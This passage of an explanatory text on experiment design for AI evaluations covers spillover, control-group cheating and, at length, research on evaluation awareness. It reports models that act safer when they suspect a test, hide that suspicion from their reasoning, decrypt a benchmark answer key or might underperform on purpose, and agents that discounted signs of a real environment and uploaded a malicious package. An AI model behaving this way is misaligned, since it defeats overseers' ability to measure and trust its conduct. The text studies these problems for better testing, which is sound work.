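In this square, each assistant also comes directly after each of the others once. A simple rotation (1234, 2341, 3412, 4123) would balance the positions too, but Assistant 2 would come right after Assistant 1 in three of the four groups, so its results would benefit from whatever people had just learned. Even a good square can mislead if one group happens to do well at a particular time, so Campbell and Stanley recommended repeating the study with different squares.

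Answer labels are worth balancing as well as question order. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) asked models pairs of questions in both orders and, for questions with lettered options, also swapped the letters, because a model's preference for the letter A could otherwise distort the results.

Another approach is a *washout period*, a break that lets the effects of one treatment fade before the next begins. It suits temporary effects, such as fatigue or a one-day limit on an account. It doesn't help much if AI has taught participants something they will remember for years, or at all if the treatments share a long conversation, because the earlier answers stay in the conversation however long the break is.

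### Spillover between agents and between people

Testers often run many agents at once and treat each run as a separate observation. If the agents share a workspace, one may fix a broken program they all need, or delete a file another needs. Separate workspaces reduce this risk, but testers should check that the separation works. METR's August 2026 investigation of an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other.

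Spillover often makes a treatment look weaker than it is, because the control group gets some of the benefit. But it can also make a treatment look stronger than it is. If an updated agent and an old one share a limit on server requests, and the updated agent uses most of it, the old agent may run out of time on tasks it could have solved if it had run alone.

In human uplift studies, spillover usually happens through conversation. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw the greatest risk in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces, where people exchange information. Participants may also swap prompts, which would spoil a comparison between people trained to use AI and people who weren't. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that recruiting everyone from one organisation makes such exchanges more likely. It also describes how spillover can happen without communication when participants in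 laboratory studies share expensive equipment. If one participant leaves microbes in a protective hood, the next person's samples may be ruined.

Researchers can reduce spillover by recruiting people who don't know each other or scheduling the groups at different times. A short, closely supervised study gives participants the fewest opportunities to share, but it also least resembles ordinary work, where people use AI for months and discuss it with coworkers.

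### Randomising whole groups

If teammates are bound to share what they learn, researchers can randomly assign whole teams to AI or no AI. Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 40% to 60%. In mixed teams, people without AI might get half the benefit from their colleagues and succeed 50% of the time, so the measured effect would be 10 percentage points instead of 20. Assigning whole teams keeps sharing within teams from shrinking the difference. The result is then the effect of giving AI to a whole team, including what its members learn from each other, which is often what an employer wants to know.

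The drawback is a loss of precision. People in the same team tend to get similar results because they share a manager, habits and equipment, so ten results from one team contain less information than ten from unrelated people. The *design effect* measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between results from the same group. With 200 results in 20 groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 200 results therefore carry as much information as about 71 independent ones (200 / 2.8).

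Imagine an experiment with 200 people in 20 teams of ten, where results within a team have a correlation of 0.2. If half the teams have AI and the success rates are 60% and 40%, an analysis that ignores the teams gives a 95% interval of about 14 points either side of the 20-point effect. The correct interval extends about 23 points either way, so it includes zero. Adding people to the same teams helps only a little, because 20 teams with this correlation can never give as much information as more than 100 independent results, even with thousands of people in each. Splitting the same 200 people into 40 teams of five would give as much information as about 111 independent results, if the correlation stayed the same.

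Campbell and Stanley likewise recommended that experiments assigning whole classrooms use many classrooms and treat each classroom's average as a single observation. With only one classroom in each condition, researchers can't separate the effect of the treatment from the difference between the two teachers.

The calculation also applies to runs of a model that share a server, an account or a workspace. Answers within one long conversation are correlated too, but most strongly between neighbouring answers. In the refusal test above, where a refusal made the next refusal 50 percentage points more likely than an answer did, 1,000 requests in a single conversation would give only about as much information as 333 in separate conversations.

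### Control participants who use AI

One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that cheating would probably be a much bigger problem in uplift studies than in drug trials, where people in the control group usually have no way to get the drug. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that control participants may use one "after hours", and that some may break the rules through carelessness or because nobody explained them clearly.

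When control participants use AI without authorisation, its effect looks smaller than it is. If AI raises success rates by 20 percentage points and a quarter of the control group gets the full benefit, the measured effect is 15 points. In a safety study, this error could make a dangerous model look harmless.

The interviewees suggested precautions including monitoring the control group, blocking AI websites on the network and lending participants restricted laptops. These work best during supervised sessions, since a restricted laptop can't stop someone from using their own phone. Researchers can also offer an amnesty after the study so that participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Safety researchers may want to offer bonuses for good results because real attackers are highly motivated, but bonuses also give control participants a reason to cheat.

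Some interviewees proposed removing people who broke the rules, but this can bias the results. Suppose 40 of 100 control participants would succeed without AI, and 60 of 100 people in the AI group succeed. Now suppose 25 control participants secretly use AI, and all of them would have failed without it. If the researchers remove them, 40 of the remaining 75 succeed, or 53%, and the effect of AI appears to be 7 percentage points instead of 20.

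Analysis by original assignment avoids this bias, as it does with dropout. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends it as the main analysis, with a second estimate, based on monitoring data, of the effect on people who followed their assignment. That estimate is

effect of use = difference in results / difference in AI use

If 90% of the AI group and 25% of the control group used AI, and their success rates differ by 13 points, the effect of using AI is 13 / 0.65 = 20 points. This assumes that assignment affects results only through AI use, and that nobody uses AI only because they were told not to. The estimate applies only to people whose AI use depended on their assignment. If some control participants hide their AI use, the difference in use will look too large, so the estimated effect will be too small.

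## Reactive arrangements: subjects that know they are tested

People who know they are in an experiment may try to work out what the experimenter wants and act on it. Campbell and Stanley used the term *reactive arrangements* for the features of an experiment that show subjects they are in one. In one classroom study, a random half of a class went to a separate room with unfamiliar teachers, and the pupils must have wondered why. An ordinary lesson doesn't produce this "I'm-a-guinea-pig" attitude, so a treatment that works in the study may not work the same way in a normal school.

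A testing effect requires an earlier test, but reactive arrangements can distort the only test a subject takes. The two overlap when a first test makes people realise they are being tested. With models, new test items help to distinguish the two effects. A model that has learned the old items gains no advantage on new ones, whereas a model that recognises the general style of a test reacts to new items just as it did to the old ones.

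Reactive arrangements could produce the whole 12-point rise in the refusal test. Suppose the model refuses 60% of harmful requests when it does not recognise a test and 80% when it does, both before and after the update. The old model recognises 10% of the requests as tests and the updated model recognises 70%:

old model: 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 60 = 62%
updated model: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74%

The update has only made the model better at spotting tests. In ordinary use, if neither version suspects a test, both refuse 60%. A frozen control would not reveal the problem, because it would score 62% again.

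### People who know which group they are in

A drug trial can give its control group a dummy pill, but participants in a human uplift study can see whether they have a chatbot. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that hiding this is often impossible. The result may therefore include an *expectancy effect*, a change caused by what participants expect AI to do for them. Researchers can hide the group assignments from graders, but this removes only the effect of the graders' expectations.

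Whether expectancy counts as an error depends on what the experiment is meant to measure. Suppose AI raises participants' success rate by 20 percentage points, and 6 of those points come from the confidence they gain by having it. An employer whose staff would gain the same confidence should expect 20 points, but a safety researcher who wants to know what the model's answers contribute should use 14.

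Strong expectations don't always affect performance. The developers in METR's first trial expected AI to speed them up and afterwards believed that it had, although it had slowed them down. Their expectations seem to have affected their judgement of their speed much more than their actual speed.

The control group can react too. Shadish and colleagues describe *compensatory rivalry*, in which people without the treatment try harder because they know that others have an advantage. It is also called the John Henry effect, after the legendary American railway worker who raced a steam drill. Uplift studies are prone to this because the control group is competing with people who have a machine. The opposite is *resentful demoralisation*, in which people who feel unfairly treated stop trying. If 60% of people with AI succeed and 40% of people without it normally would, the true effect is 20 points.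 If rivalry raises the control group's success rate to 46%, the measured effect shrinks to 14 points, and if demoralisation lowers that rate to 34%, the measured effect grows to 26.

The evidence for the best-known example of people reacting to a study is much weaker than its reputation suggests. In the 1920s, researchers varied the lighting at Western Electric's Hawthorne factory near Chicago. According to the usual story, output rose after every change, even when the lights got dimmer, because the workers knew they were being studied. The economists Steven Levitt and John List recovered the original data and reported in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2011) that this pattern did not exist. The lighting was changed on Sundays, and output was higher on the following Monday than on the Saturday before, but it also rose on Mondays in weeks without a change. Campbell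 and Stanley would have called this history, a category in which they included calendar effects. Levitt and List did find hints of a subtler reaction to the experiments, so the data don't rule out a Hawthorne effect.

### External validity or construct validity?

In 1963, reactive arrangements counted as a threat to external validity, because a treatment might affect people who knew about the experiment differently from people who didn't. Shadish, Cook and Campbell moved reactivity to construct validity in 2002, because what participants think of the experiment is part of the treatment they receive. On this view, "AI assistance" may be the wrong name for a treatment that is really "AI assistance plus the knowledge that researchers are watching".

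The classification matters because each kind of threat suggests a different remedy. A developer who worries about external validity may repeat the refusal test on ten other benchmarks. If all ten look like tests, the updated model may do better on every one, and the developer will conclude that the effect generalises. A developer who worries about construct validity will ask whether the score measures refusal in general or only refusal by a model that recognises a test. More benchmarks of the same kind won't answer this, so the developer has to vary how recognisable the test is.

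### The argument that safety scores are too high

Many safety researchers worry that evaluation awareness makes models look safer than they are. The argument has four premises:

1. Models can tell tests from ordinary use.
2. They do so during a test without anyone asking.
3. Recognising a test changes what they do.
4. The change makes them look safer.

If all four are true, safety scores overstate how safe models are in ordinary use. This conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that models suspect a test more often during tests than during real work, because a model that suspected a test equally often in both would get an accurate score.

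### Can models recognise tests?

The evidence for the first premise is good. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment in which Needham and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to judge whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test. Half the transcripts came from tests and half from real use, and each half contained equal numbers of chats and agent tasks.

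| | Best models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Chats** | 0.71 to 0.77 | 0.81 |
| **Agent tasks** | 0.95 | 0.996 |

On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. A score of 0.95 means that, given one random test and one random piece of real work, the model would rate the test as more test-like 95% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 0.83. Some models also identified the benchmark that a transcript came from.

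However, all the models classified too many conversations as tests. A model can very reliably rank tests as more test-like than real conversations and still misclassify far too many real conversations as tests.

The choice of transcripts can also distort the measurement. If the real-use transcripts come from a mixture of models, the tested model may be responding to which model wrote a transcript instead of whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a newer benchmark of this ability, treats such a mixture as a confound and uses the tested model's own transcripts as the reference.

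Whether a model recognizes a test depends heavily on how testers build it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested four models as research assistants inside an AI company. The testers copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had another model play the user. They then took tasks from their staff's real use of Claude Code and ran them in this simulated environment. When models had to say which of two transcripts came from a test, the best got 62% right, and most did worse than guessing. But the models could still pick out the scenarios that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, because the tasks themselves were suspicious.

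EvalAwareBench, released in 2026, separates such cues by turning them on and off individually in paired safety and capability tasks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators found models more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. The paper also cites conflicting evidence on model size. Awareness grew with size in work by Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), but in a comparison of 37 open models by Nayan and colleagues (2026), training to follow instructions mattered and size did not.

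Some researchers doubt that this is recognition at all. Part of the evidence for recognition comes from *linear probes*, simple formulas that sort a model's internal activity into two classes. Heidari and colleagues found that probes could separate benchmark prompts from real conversations in all six open models they examined. But benchmark questions have a distinctive layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* partly controlled for layout and genre, and found that probes responded overwhelmingly to the standard benchmark format and failed on free-form prompts.

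This objection weakens the claim that models have a concept of being tested, but if a model refuses more requests when they look like benchmark items, its score is still unrepresentative, whatever the reason. The remedy does depend on the reason, because a developer can fix a reaction to layout by changing the layout, but that won't help if the model is reacting to an implausible task.

### Do models notice without being asked?

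Needham and colleagues found that merely asking a model whether it was being tested sometimes led it to conclude that it was. Researchers therefore also count *stated awareness*, meaning unprompted remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning or answer. In the sabotage scenarios, which are unusual, Souly and colleagues found such remarks in 36.3% of cases with reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 17.1% for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

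The rate of stated awareness depends on the judge that labels the responses and on its instructions, so a published rate means little without those instructions. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, had model judges label the same 2,326 episodes three times, varying the judge and its instructions. The judges agreed fairly well, finding awareness in 299, 353 and 365 episodes, or 13% to 16%. The rates for the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, were near zero every time. Heidari and colleagues got a much less stable result. A cautious judge that scored answers from 0 to 3 found some awareness in about 3% to 6% of answers from trained versions of the Olmo 3 models. When the judge scored the same answers from 0 to 100, it gave 57% to 67% of them a score above zero.

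A fall in stated awareness may also be misleading. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report that Anthropic published with the model) includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, summarise:

| | Identified the test when asked afterwards | Mentioned it unprompted |
|---|---|---|
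| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 45.5% | 2.3% |

Awareness more than tripled by the measure in the first column but almost disappeared by the measure in the second. The newer model may notice tests without mentioning them, or it may notice only when asked.

Models also mention possible testing in real conversations. Donnelly and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, mentioned that somebody might be evaluating it in 14.0% of its answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and 7.5% on StrongREJECT, a similar set. The rate in WildChat, a collection of real conversations, was 9.5%. WildChat represents ordinary use imperfectly, since some of its users were trying to get around safeguards. Still, these figures cast doubt on the assumption that models suspect a test much more often during tests than in real use.

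Training can change how often a model says it is being tested, even if nobody intends it to. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* tracked this through an open model's training, using eight answers to each of 444 harmful requests. Stated awareness was rare after the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It rose when the model learned from example answers, many of which mentioned tests. It fell when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, then rose again, by about half on average, when training rewarded the model for correct results. A developer therefore can't assume that a safety update leaves awareness unchanged.

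### Does recognition change what a model does?

In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, Aranguri and Bloom (2026) report that models tend to behave more safely in answers where they mention being tested. Such mentions appeared in about 3% to 6% of answers across a wide range of safety benchmarks, and the refusal rate was 3 to 18 percentage points higher in those answers than in the others.

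A model can refuse more often when it mentions a test even if awareness has no effect, because the requests that most obviously look like tests may also be the ones it would refuse anyway. Suppose a model refuses 90% of 500 blatant requests and 34% of 500 subtle ones, for an overall rate of 62%. It mentions a test in 200 of its answers to the blatant requests and in none of its answers to the subtle ones, and the mention never affects whether it refuses. It then refuses 90% of the requests where it mentions a test and 55% of the other 800. A developer who deleted the 200 "aware" answers to clean up the data would wrongly lower the refusal rate from 62% to 55%.

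*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* avoids this error by comparing answers to the same request. On FORTRESS, a benchmark of harmful requests with realistic background, the model's tendency to refuse more often when it mentioned a test varied greatly during training. This tendency seemed to grow in the final stage, but the estimates were noisy.

To find out whether test awareness causes refusals, researchers can edit a model's reasoning. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) did this with eight open models and four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They inserted a sentence about being tested into reasoning that had none, then let the model continue. To control for the effect of the interruption itself, they also inserted sentences in which the model reflected on its own thinking but did not mention tests.

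They also did the reverse. They cut the reasoning just before it first mentioned a test, then restarted the model from that point until it finished without mentioning one. In the control, they cut the reasoning just after that mention, so the model continued with it in place.

Inserting awareness sentences a third of the way through had almost no effect on any of the four benchmarks, and removing such sentences caused only small changes. Inserting them at the very start had a larger effect, especially on political questions, where noncommittal answers increased by 11.3 points. Knecht and colleagues suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards, so a late mention reflects the answer more than it influences it.

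Some large differences between models don't show up in the averages. In one comparison on political questions, an awareness sentence moved GPT-OSS-120b 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers, while other models became noncommittal. On the safety benchmark, Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect.

Aranguri and Bloom found that stated awareness caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more requests on FORTRESS. Kimi K2.5 was also one of Knecht and colleagues' eight models, but it showed almost no shift on their safety benchmark. Since the model was the same, the disagreement probably comes from the tests. Knecht and colleagues' models rarely behaved unsafely on that benchmark to begin with, so awareness had little room to make them safer. FORTRESS may contain more borderline requests, where a small influence can change an answer to a refusal. Neither result justifies a general claim about all models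 and tests.

A model's behavior also depends on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes remarks such as "the user is testing my boundaries" from remarks about a test of the model's ability to follow instructions. On FORTRESS, Qwen3-32B's compliance rate was 24 to 46 points higher with the second kind of remark than with the first. The effects were much smaller in a comparison that used edited reasoning, where remarks about boundaries raised refusals by 3.9 points and remarks about ability raised them by a statistically insignificant 0.8. The paper warns that even these figures may not be causal, because the comparison kept only answers in which the model didn't bring up tests again, and those answers may be unusual.

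### Does it make them look safer?

Editing sentences changes what a model writes. *Steering* changes its internal activity directly, by adding a pattern that researchers associate with awareness or subtracting it. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem measured how often steered models carried out harmful tasks in realistic scenarios:

| | No steering | Towards awareness | Away from awareness |
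|---|---|---|---|
| **QwQ** | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| **Qwen3** | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| **Distill-Qwen** | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

Only Qwen3 supports the concern that awareness of being tested hides harmful behaviour, since it carried out twice as many harmful tasks when the researchers suppressed that awareness. The other two models were more harmful when aware, perhaps because a model that takes a request to be a test treats it as harmless. A test that those two recognised would therefore overstate their risk.

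Anthropic's experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 support the worry. Anthropic suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one for "fake or suspicious content", and the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, discusses these results from the model's system card in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Heidari and colleagues also cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions.

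Steering can also damage a model in ways unrelated to test awareness. When Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B strongly, it sometimes returned empty answers. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" may also help a model detect scams, so suppressing it could cause misbehaviour without affecting the model's awareness of being tested.

The fourth premise is therefore true of some models on some tests and false of others. Stated awareness is also a poor explanation for the 12-point gain in the refusal test. If 6% of answers mention a test and awareness adds 18 points to the refusal rate, the highest figures Aranguri and Bloom found, awareness contributes 0.06 × 18, or about 1 point. With the same 18-point effect, the update would have to raise the share of answers that mention a test by 67 percentage points to produce the full gain. A developer who found such a jump should worry, but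 low rates of stated awareness are not evidence that a large safety gain is false.

Awareness can also affect capability tests. Heidari and colleagues describe rare cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, after failing to find an answer on the web, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded on 2 of 1,266 problems, which adds less than 0.2 points to the score. A model could also deliberately lower its score to hide what it can do.

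### Awareness that a model does not state

The editing experiments only test stated awareness. If a model has already recognised a test, deleting the sentence that mentions it may leave the recognition in place. Knecht and colleagues found signs of this when they removed remarks about tests. Models often wrote another, and many attempts reached the limit of 20 tries without producing reasoning free of such remarks. Inserting a sentence may likewise fail to make a model believe it is being tested if it did not already. Recognition could therefore have a large effect even if editing the words has almost none.

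Montoya, Haskins and Adams show in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that models can behave differently in tests even when their reasoning does not mention being tested. They studied models trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. They resampled one model's reasoning until they detected no mention of a test, and the model still used type hints 7.0 points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. Other researchers had deliberately trained this habit into the models, so the gaps show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

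Knowledge about testing may have a similar effect. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents that described how researchers design evaluations. The documents contained no test items, so this differs from training contamination. On a test of AI agents, a Nemotron model's average rate of harmful actions fell from 39.7% to 2.8% after the training. The trained model was also safer on most of the benchmarks when the researchers counted only answers that didn't mention a test. A developer who saw such a drop after a safety update could mistake it for a real improvement, and would find no sign of the problem in the model's reasoning.

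Researchers who want to detect unstated awareness lack a reliable record of when it occurs. In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one with a *model organism*, a model trained to have a particular property that researchers want to study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 documents about a fictional company whose models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning, but kept the symbol in its answers.

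How often the symbol appeared depended strongly on what the model was told about the setting. On HarmBench, it appeared in 5.0% of answers when the instructions only told the model that it belonged to the fictional company's series, and in 94.3% when they also described the conversation as an evaluation. Without that description, the model mainly used the symbol on questions that resembled exams, including in 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The model therefore better represents how an AI system recognises an exam than how it recognises a safety test.

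Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity before it appeared. They used ten linear probes and two newer families of methods, and built them all on the original model so that none could simply learn what the symbol meant. None consistently beat chance, possibly because the training attached the symbol to something slightly different from the original model's awareness. But the researchers had expected this case to be easy because the model relied on obvious cues, so a negative reading from such a detector is weak evidence that a model is unaware of a test. Heidari and colleagues also found that their probes' scores were almost unrelated to whether a model mentioned a test in a given answer.

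### Mistaking real work for a test

A model can also make the opposite error and treat a real environment as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) analyses four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models saw evidence that the environment was real, discounted it, and carried on recklessly. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned.

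A model can be more likely to carry out harmful tasks when it takes a scenario to be hypothetical. In Abdelnabi and Salem's experiments, QwQ carried out 36.2% of harmful tasks in realistic scenarios and 69.7% in hypothetical ones. The other three models they tested also had higher rates in hypothetical scenarios.

This error complicates the choice between an obvious simulation and a realistic test. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 10% of tasks that it believes are simulated and 1% of tasks that it believes are real, and that it mistakes 20% of real tasks for simulations. Its rate of harmful actions in real work is

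0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8%

An obvious simulation would give a rate of 10%, which is far too high, while a test so realistic that the agent never suspects it would give 1%, which is too low. Testers need both rates, as well as how often the agent mistakes real work for a test. Needham and colleagues found that models apply the label "test" too often, which suggests that such mistakes may be common.

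*SayDo* counts recognising a simulation separately from recognising a test, because a model that controls a robot in a simulated kitchen may notice that the kitchen is computer-generated without concluding that it is being tested.

### Making tests look like ordinary use

Campbell and Stanley advised disguising experiments as normal school life. Their favourite example was a 1958 study by Page, in which 74 teachers rolled a specially marked die to decide which pupils got written comments on a regular exam. The next regular exam measured the effect. As far as anyone could tell, none of the 2,139 pupils knew about the experiment.

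Disguising a test from an agent starts with realistic tools and users. Souly and colleagues built an imitation of Claude Code on Petri, an open-source testing program, and models made fewer remarks about tests in it than in standard Petri. Small details of the instructions may matter too. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated test awareness even in capable models. But it also found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. A more realistic scenario can't make it normal for a company to give an agent an easy opportunity for sabotage. Souly and colleagues point out that the model's suspicion is harmless if real users assign the same odd tasks, because the model would then be equally suspicious in use. But testers often study tasks that no real user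 has yet given a model, so they can't check whether this is true.

Some methods of hiding a test involve selecting among results. The model that runs Petri's scenarios can rewind a conversation and try another approach when the tested model appears suspicious. In the final version, the tested model may not suspect a test, or it may suspect one without mentioning it. Souly and colleagues therefore report results for the last version of each conversation, for any version, and for the average of all versions.

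Testers can also rewrite existing items. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* uses a linear probe to score how realistic each prompt looks, rewrites the prompts to look more like real use without changing their meaning, and compares the answers to both versions. On 371 role-playing items, rewriting raised the average realism score by 30%. This method shares the weakness of probes. If the probe responds mainly to layout, the rewritten prompts may score as realistic while the model still detects signs of a test.

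### Tests built from real usage

A developer can avoid much of the need for disguise by starting from real conversations. One method is to give both the old and the updated model requests that users have sent. This works well for opening messages but is harder for later ones, because what a user wrote next depended on the original answer. Souly and colleagues had a model summarise their staff's real coding sessions into tasks and ran the tasks afresh. This let the conversation develop but again required a simulated user. The real sessions also came from one organisation and one model, so other companies' work might look quite different.

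The closest equivalent of Page's die is to assign real users' conversations at random to the old or the updated model, which leaves no test for the model to recognise. However, if one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful request, the developer must search two million conversations to find 1,000 such requests for each model. Any dangerous answers would go to real people. Privacy also limits what outside testers can see, and removing personal details from stored conversations may leave blanks that make them look artificial. The mix of requests in real traffic differs from that in a safety benchmark, though testers can partly correct for this by reweighting.

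Live comparisons are therefore best for common behaviour, such as refusals of harmless questions. Developers still have to write tests for rare and dangerous requests.

### Measuring recognition

Testers can measure how often models recognise a test by counting unprompted remarks, asking the model afterwards, or using a probe. The Opus figures show how far counts of remarks and the model's later answers can disagree, and Donnelly and colleagues' results give little reason to trust probes. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri proposes measuring how likely a model is to write a sentence about being tested, even if it doesn't write one. According to Heidari and colleagues, this method separates tests from real use with 10 to 100 times fewer runs than counting remarks. It may still miss a model that has learned never to put its suspicions into words.

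A result is easier to interpret when a model often mentions being tested than when it rarely does. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. If the model had rarely mentioned it, that would not have shown that the assessment was sound.

A developer can avoid relying on any detector by varying how recognisable the test is and watching the score. Suppose the developer rewrites each of the 1,000 harmful requests to resemble an ordinary user's message, and gives both versions to both models:

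| | Old model | Updated model | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original requests** | 62% | 74% | 12 points |
| **Rewritten requests** | 60% | 63% | 3 points |

The two effects differ by 9 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 15 if the answers are independent. Most of the improvement seems to depend on the original wording. The cause may be evaluation awareness, or the update may have taught the model to refuse particular phrases that the rewriting removed. In either case, the developer shouldn't promise users a 12-point improvement. If the two effects had been equal, the developer would have learned less, because the updated model might have recognised the rewritten requests as a test too.

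## External validity: from the test to other conditions

A safety update may work well on one kind of request and hardly at all on another, so the effect a developer reports depends on which requests the test included. The effect may also differ between people, settings, model versions and dates.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| **People** | An AI tutor helps students who check its answers and misleads those who don't |
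| **Tasks** | An assistant speeds up small repairs to a program but not large ones |
| **Setting** | An update raises refusals of single messages but not in long conversations |
| **Model version** | A training method makes one model more honest and has no effect on its successor |
| **Date** | A chatbot beats a search engine until the search engine adds AI |

Each row describes an interaction, the k in the algebra of the first section, so a control group alone doesn't reveal it.

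### Why logic can't settle the question

The doubts that Campbell and Stanley had about external validity rest on three premises:

1. An experiment demonstrates an effect only under the conditions that its groups had in common, such as their age, region and date.
2. A claim about other conditions assumes that the differences don't alter the effect.
3. The experiment can't test this assumption, because it didn't vary those conditions.

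Logic alone never justifies generalizing an experiment's result to untested conditions. Adding conditions to the experiment widens the range it covers but still leaves others untested. For example, a test in ten languages doesn't cover an eleventh.

Campbell and Stanley still thought it reasonable to generalise because of what they called the "stickiness" of nature, meaning that the closer two events are in time, space or any other measured quantity, the more they tend to follow the same laws. A developer whose update works in Spanish can guess that it will work in Portuguese, and then check by repeating the experiment in Portuguese.

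With models, it is hard to tell which conditions are close to those of the test. In the study that Lin describes, relabelling the options reversed many of the models' moral preferences, so testers can't rely on their own sense of which changes are trivial. They can, however, check the effect of a change in wording with little effort.

Campbell and Stanley wanted experiments to resemble the conditions of use as closely as internal validity allows. They pointed out that physics and chemistry advanced through artificial laboratory work, where researchers cared little whether their experiments were representative and mainly wanted others to be able to repeat them.

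### Reweighting a test to match its use

Suppose the refusal test contains 500 requests that look like test items and 500 that look like ordinary messages:

| | Old model | Updated model | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test-like requests** | 64% | 86% | 22 points |
| **Ordinary requests** | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| **All requests** | 62% | 74% | 12 points |

The 12-point rise is correct for this half-and-half set. But if only 5% of the harmful requests in actual use look like test items, the effect in use is 0.05 × 22 + 0.95 × 2 = 3 points. The general formula is

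effect in use = w<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + …

where d is the effect in each group of requests and w is that group's share of actual use. The shares add up to 1.

To use the formula, the developer has to measure the effect in every group that occurs in use and know each group's share, which means sorting real and test requests by the same rule. If the share is uncertain, the developer can report a range. Here the effect is 2 + 20w, where w is the share of test-like requests, so a share between 1% and 20% gives an effect between 2.2 and 6 points.

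The formula also assumes that the update has the same effect on each group of requests in the test as in use. This fails if the ordinary requests in the test are all single messages, while many real ones come at the end of long conversations where the update does nothing. Each group's share of requests can also change after release, for example if people learn which wording gets past the update.

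Reweighting often makes an estimate less precise, because most of the weight may fall on a small part of the data. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the original 12-point estimate runs from about 8 to 16. The interval for the reweighted 3-point estimate runs from about −3 to 9, so the update may have no benefit in use. Narrowing that interval to ±2 points would take roughly 4,000 ordinary requests instead of 500.

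Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, apply the same reasoning to easy and hard questions. Two models may do equally well on easy questions and very differently on hard ones, in which case a benchmark of mostly easy questions will make them look alike. The paper proves a limit on the resulting error:

|difference on the benchmark − difference in use| ≤ L × W

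Difficulty runs from 0 to 1. W is the average distance that the benchmark's questions would have to move along this scale to match the mix in use, and L is the fastest rate at which the difference between the models changes along it. The formula applies to the refusal test if ordinary requests count as 0 and test-like ones as 1. Cutting the share of test-like requests from 50% to 5% means moving 45% of all requests the whole distance, so W is 0.45. The effect changes by 20 points over that distance, so L is 20 and the limit is 20 × 0.45 = 9 points, which equals the error here (12 − 3). In practice, testers seldom know L, because estimating it takes measurements along the whole scale.

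Sun and colleagues compared the difficulty of the questions in 25 popular benchmarks with an even spread of difficulty, and found a W of at least 0.10 in 10 of them. They chose an even spread as a neutral target for when the mix of difficulty in actual use is unknown. The result therefore doesn't show that those ten benchmarks misrepresent any particular use, which may also have an uneven mix.

Reweighting cannot make up for missing questions. If a benchmark has no questions in some range of difficulty, a model may improve within that range without its score changing, no matter how many times the tester repeats the benchmark. Sun and colleagues rewrote existing questions to fill such gaps. Adding three questions to a benchmark shrank its three largest gaps by a combined 21% to 39%.

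### Mook's defence of unrepresentative experiments

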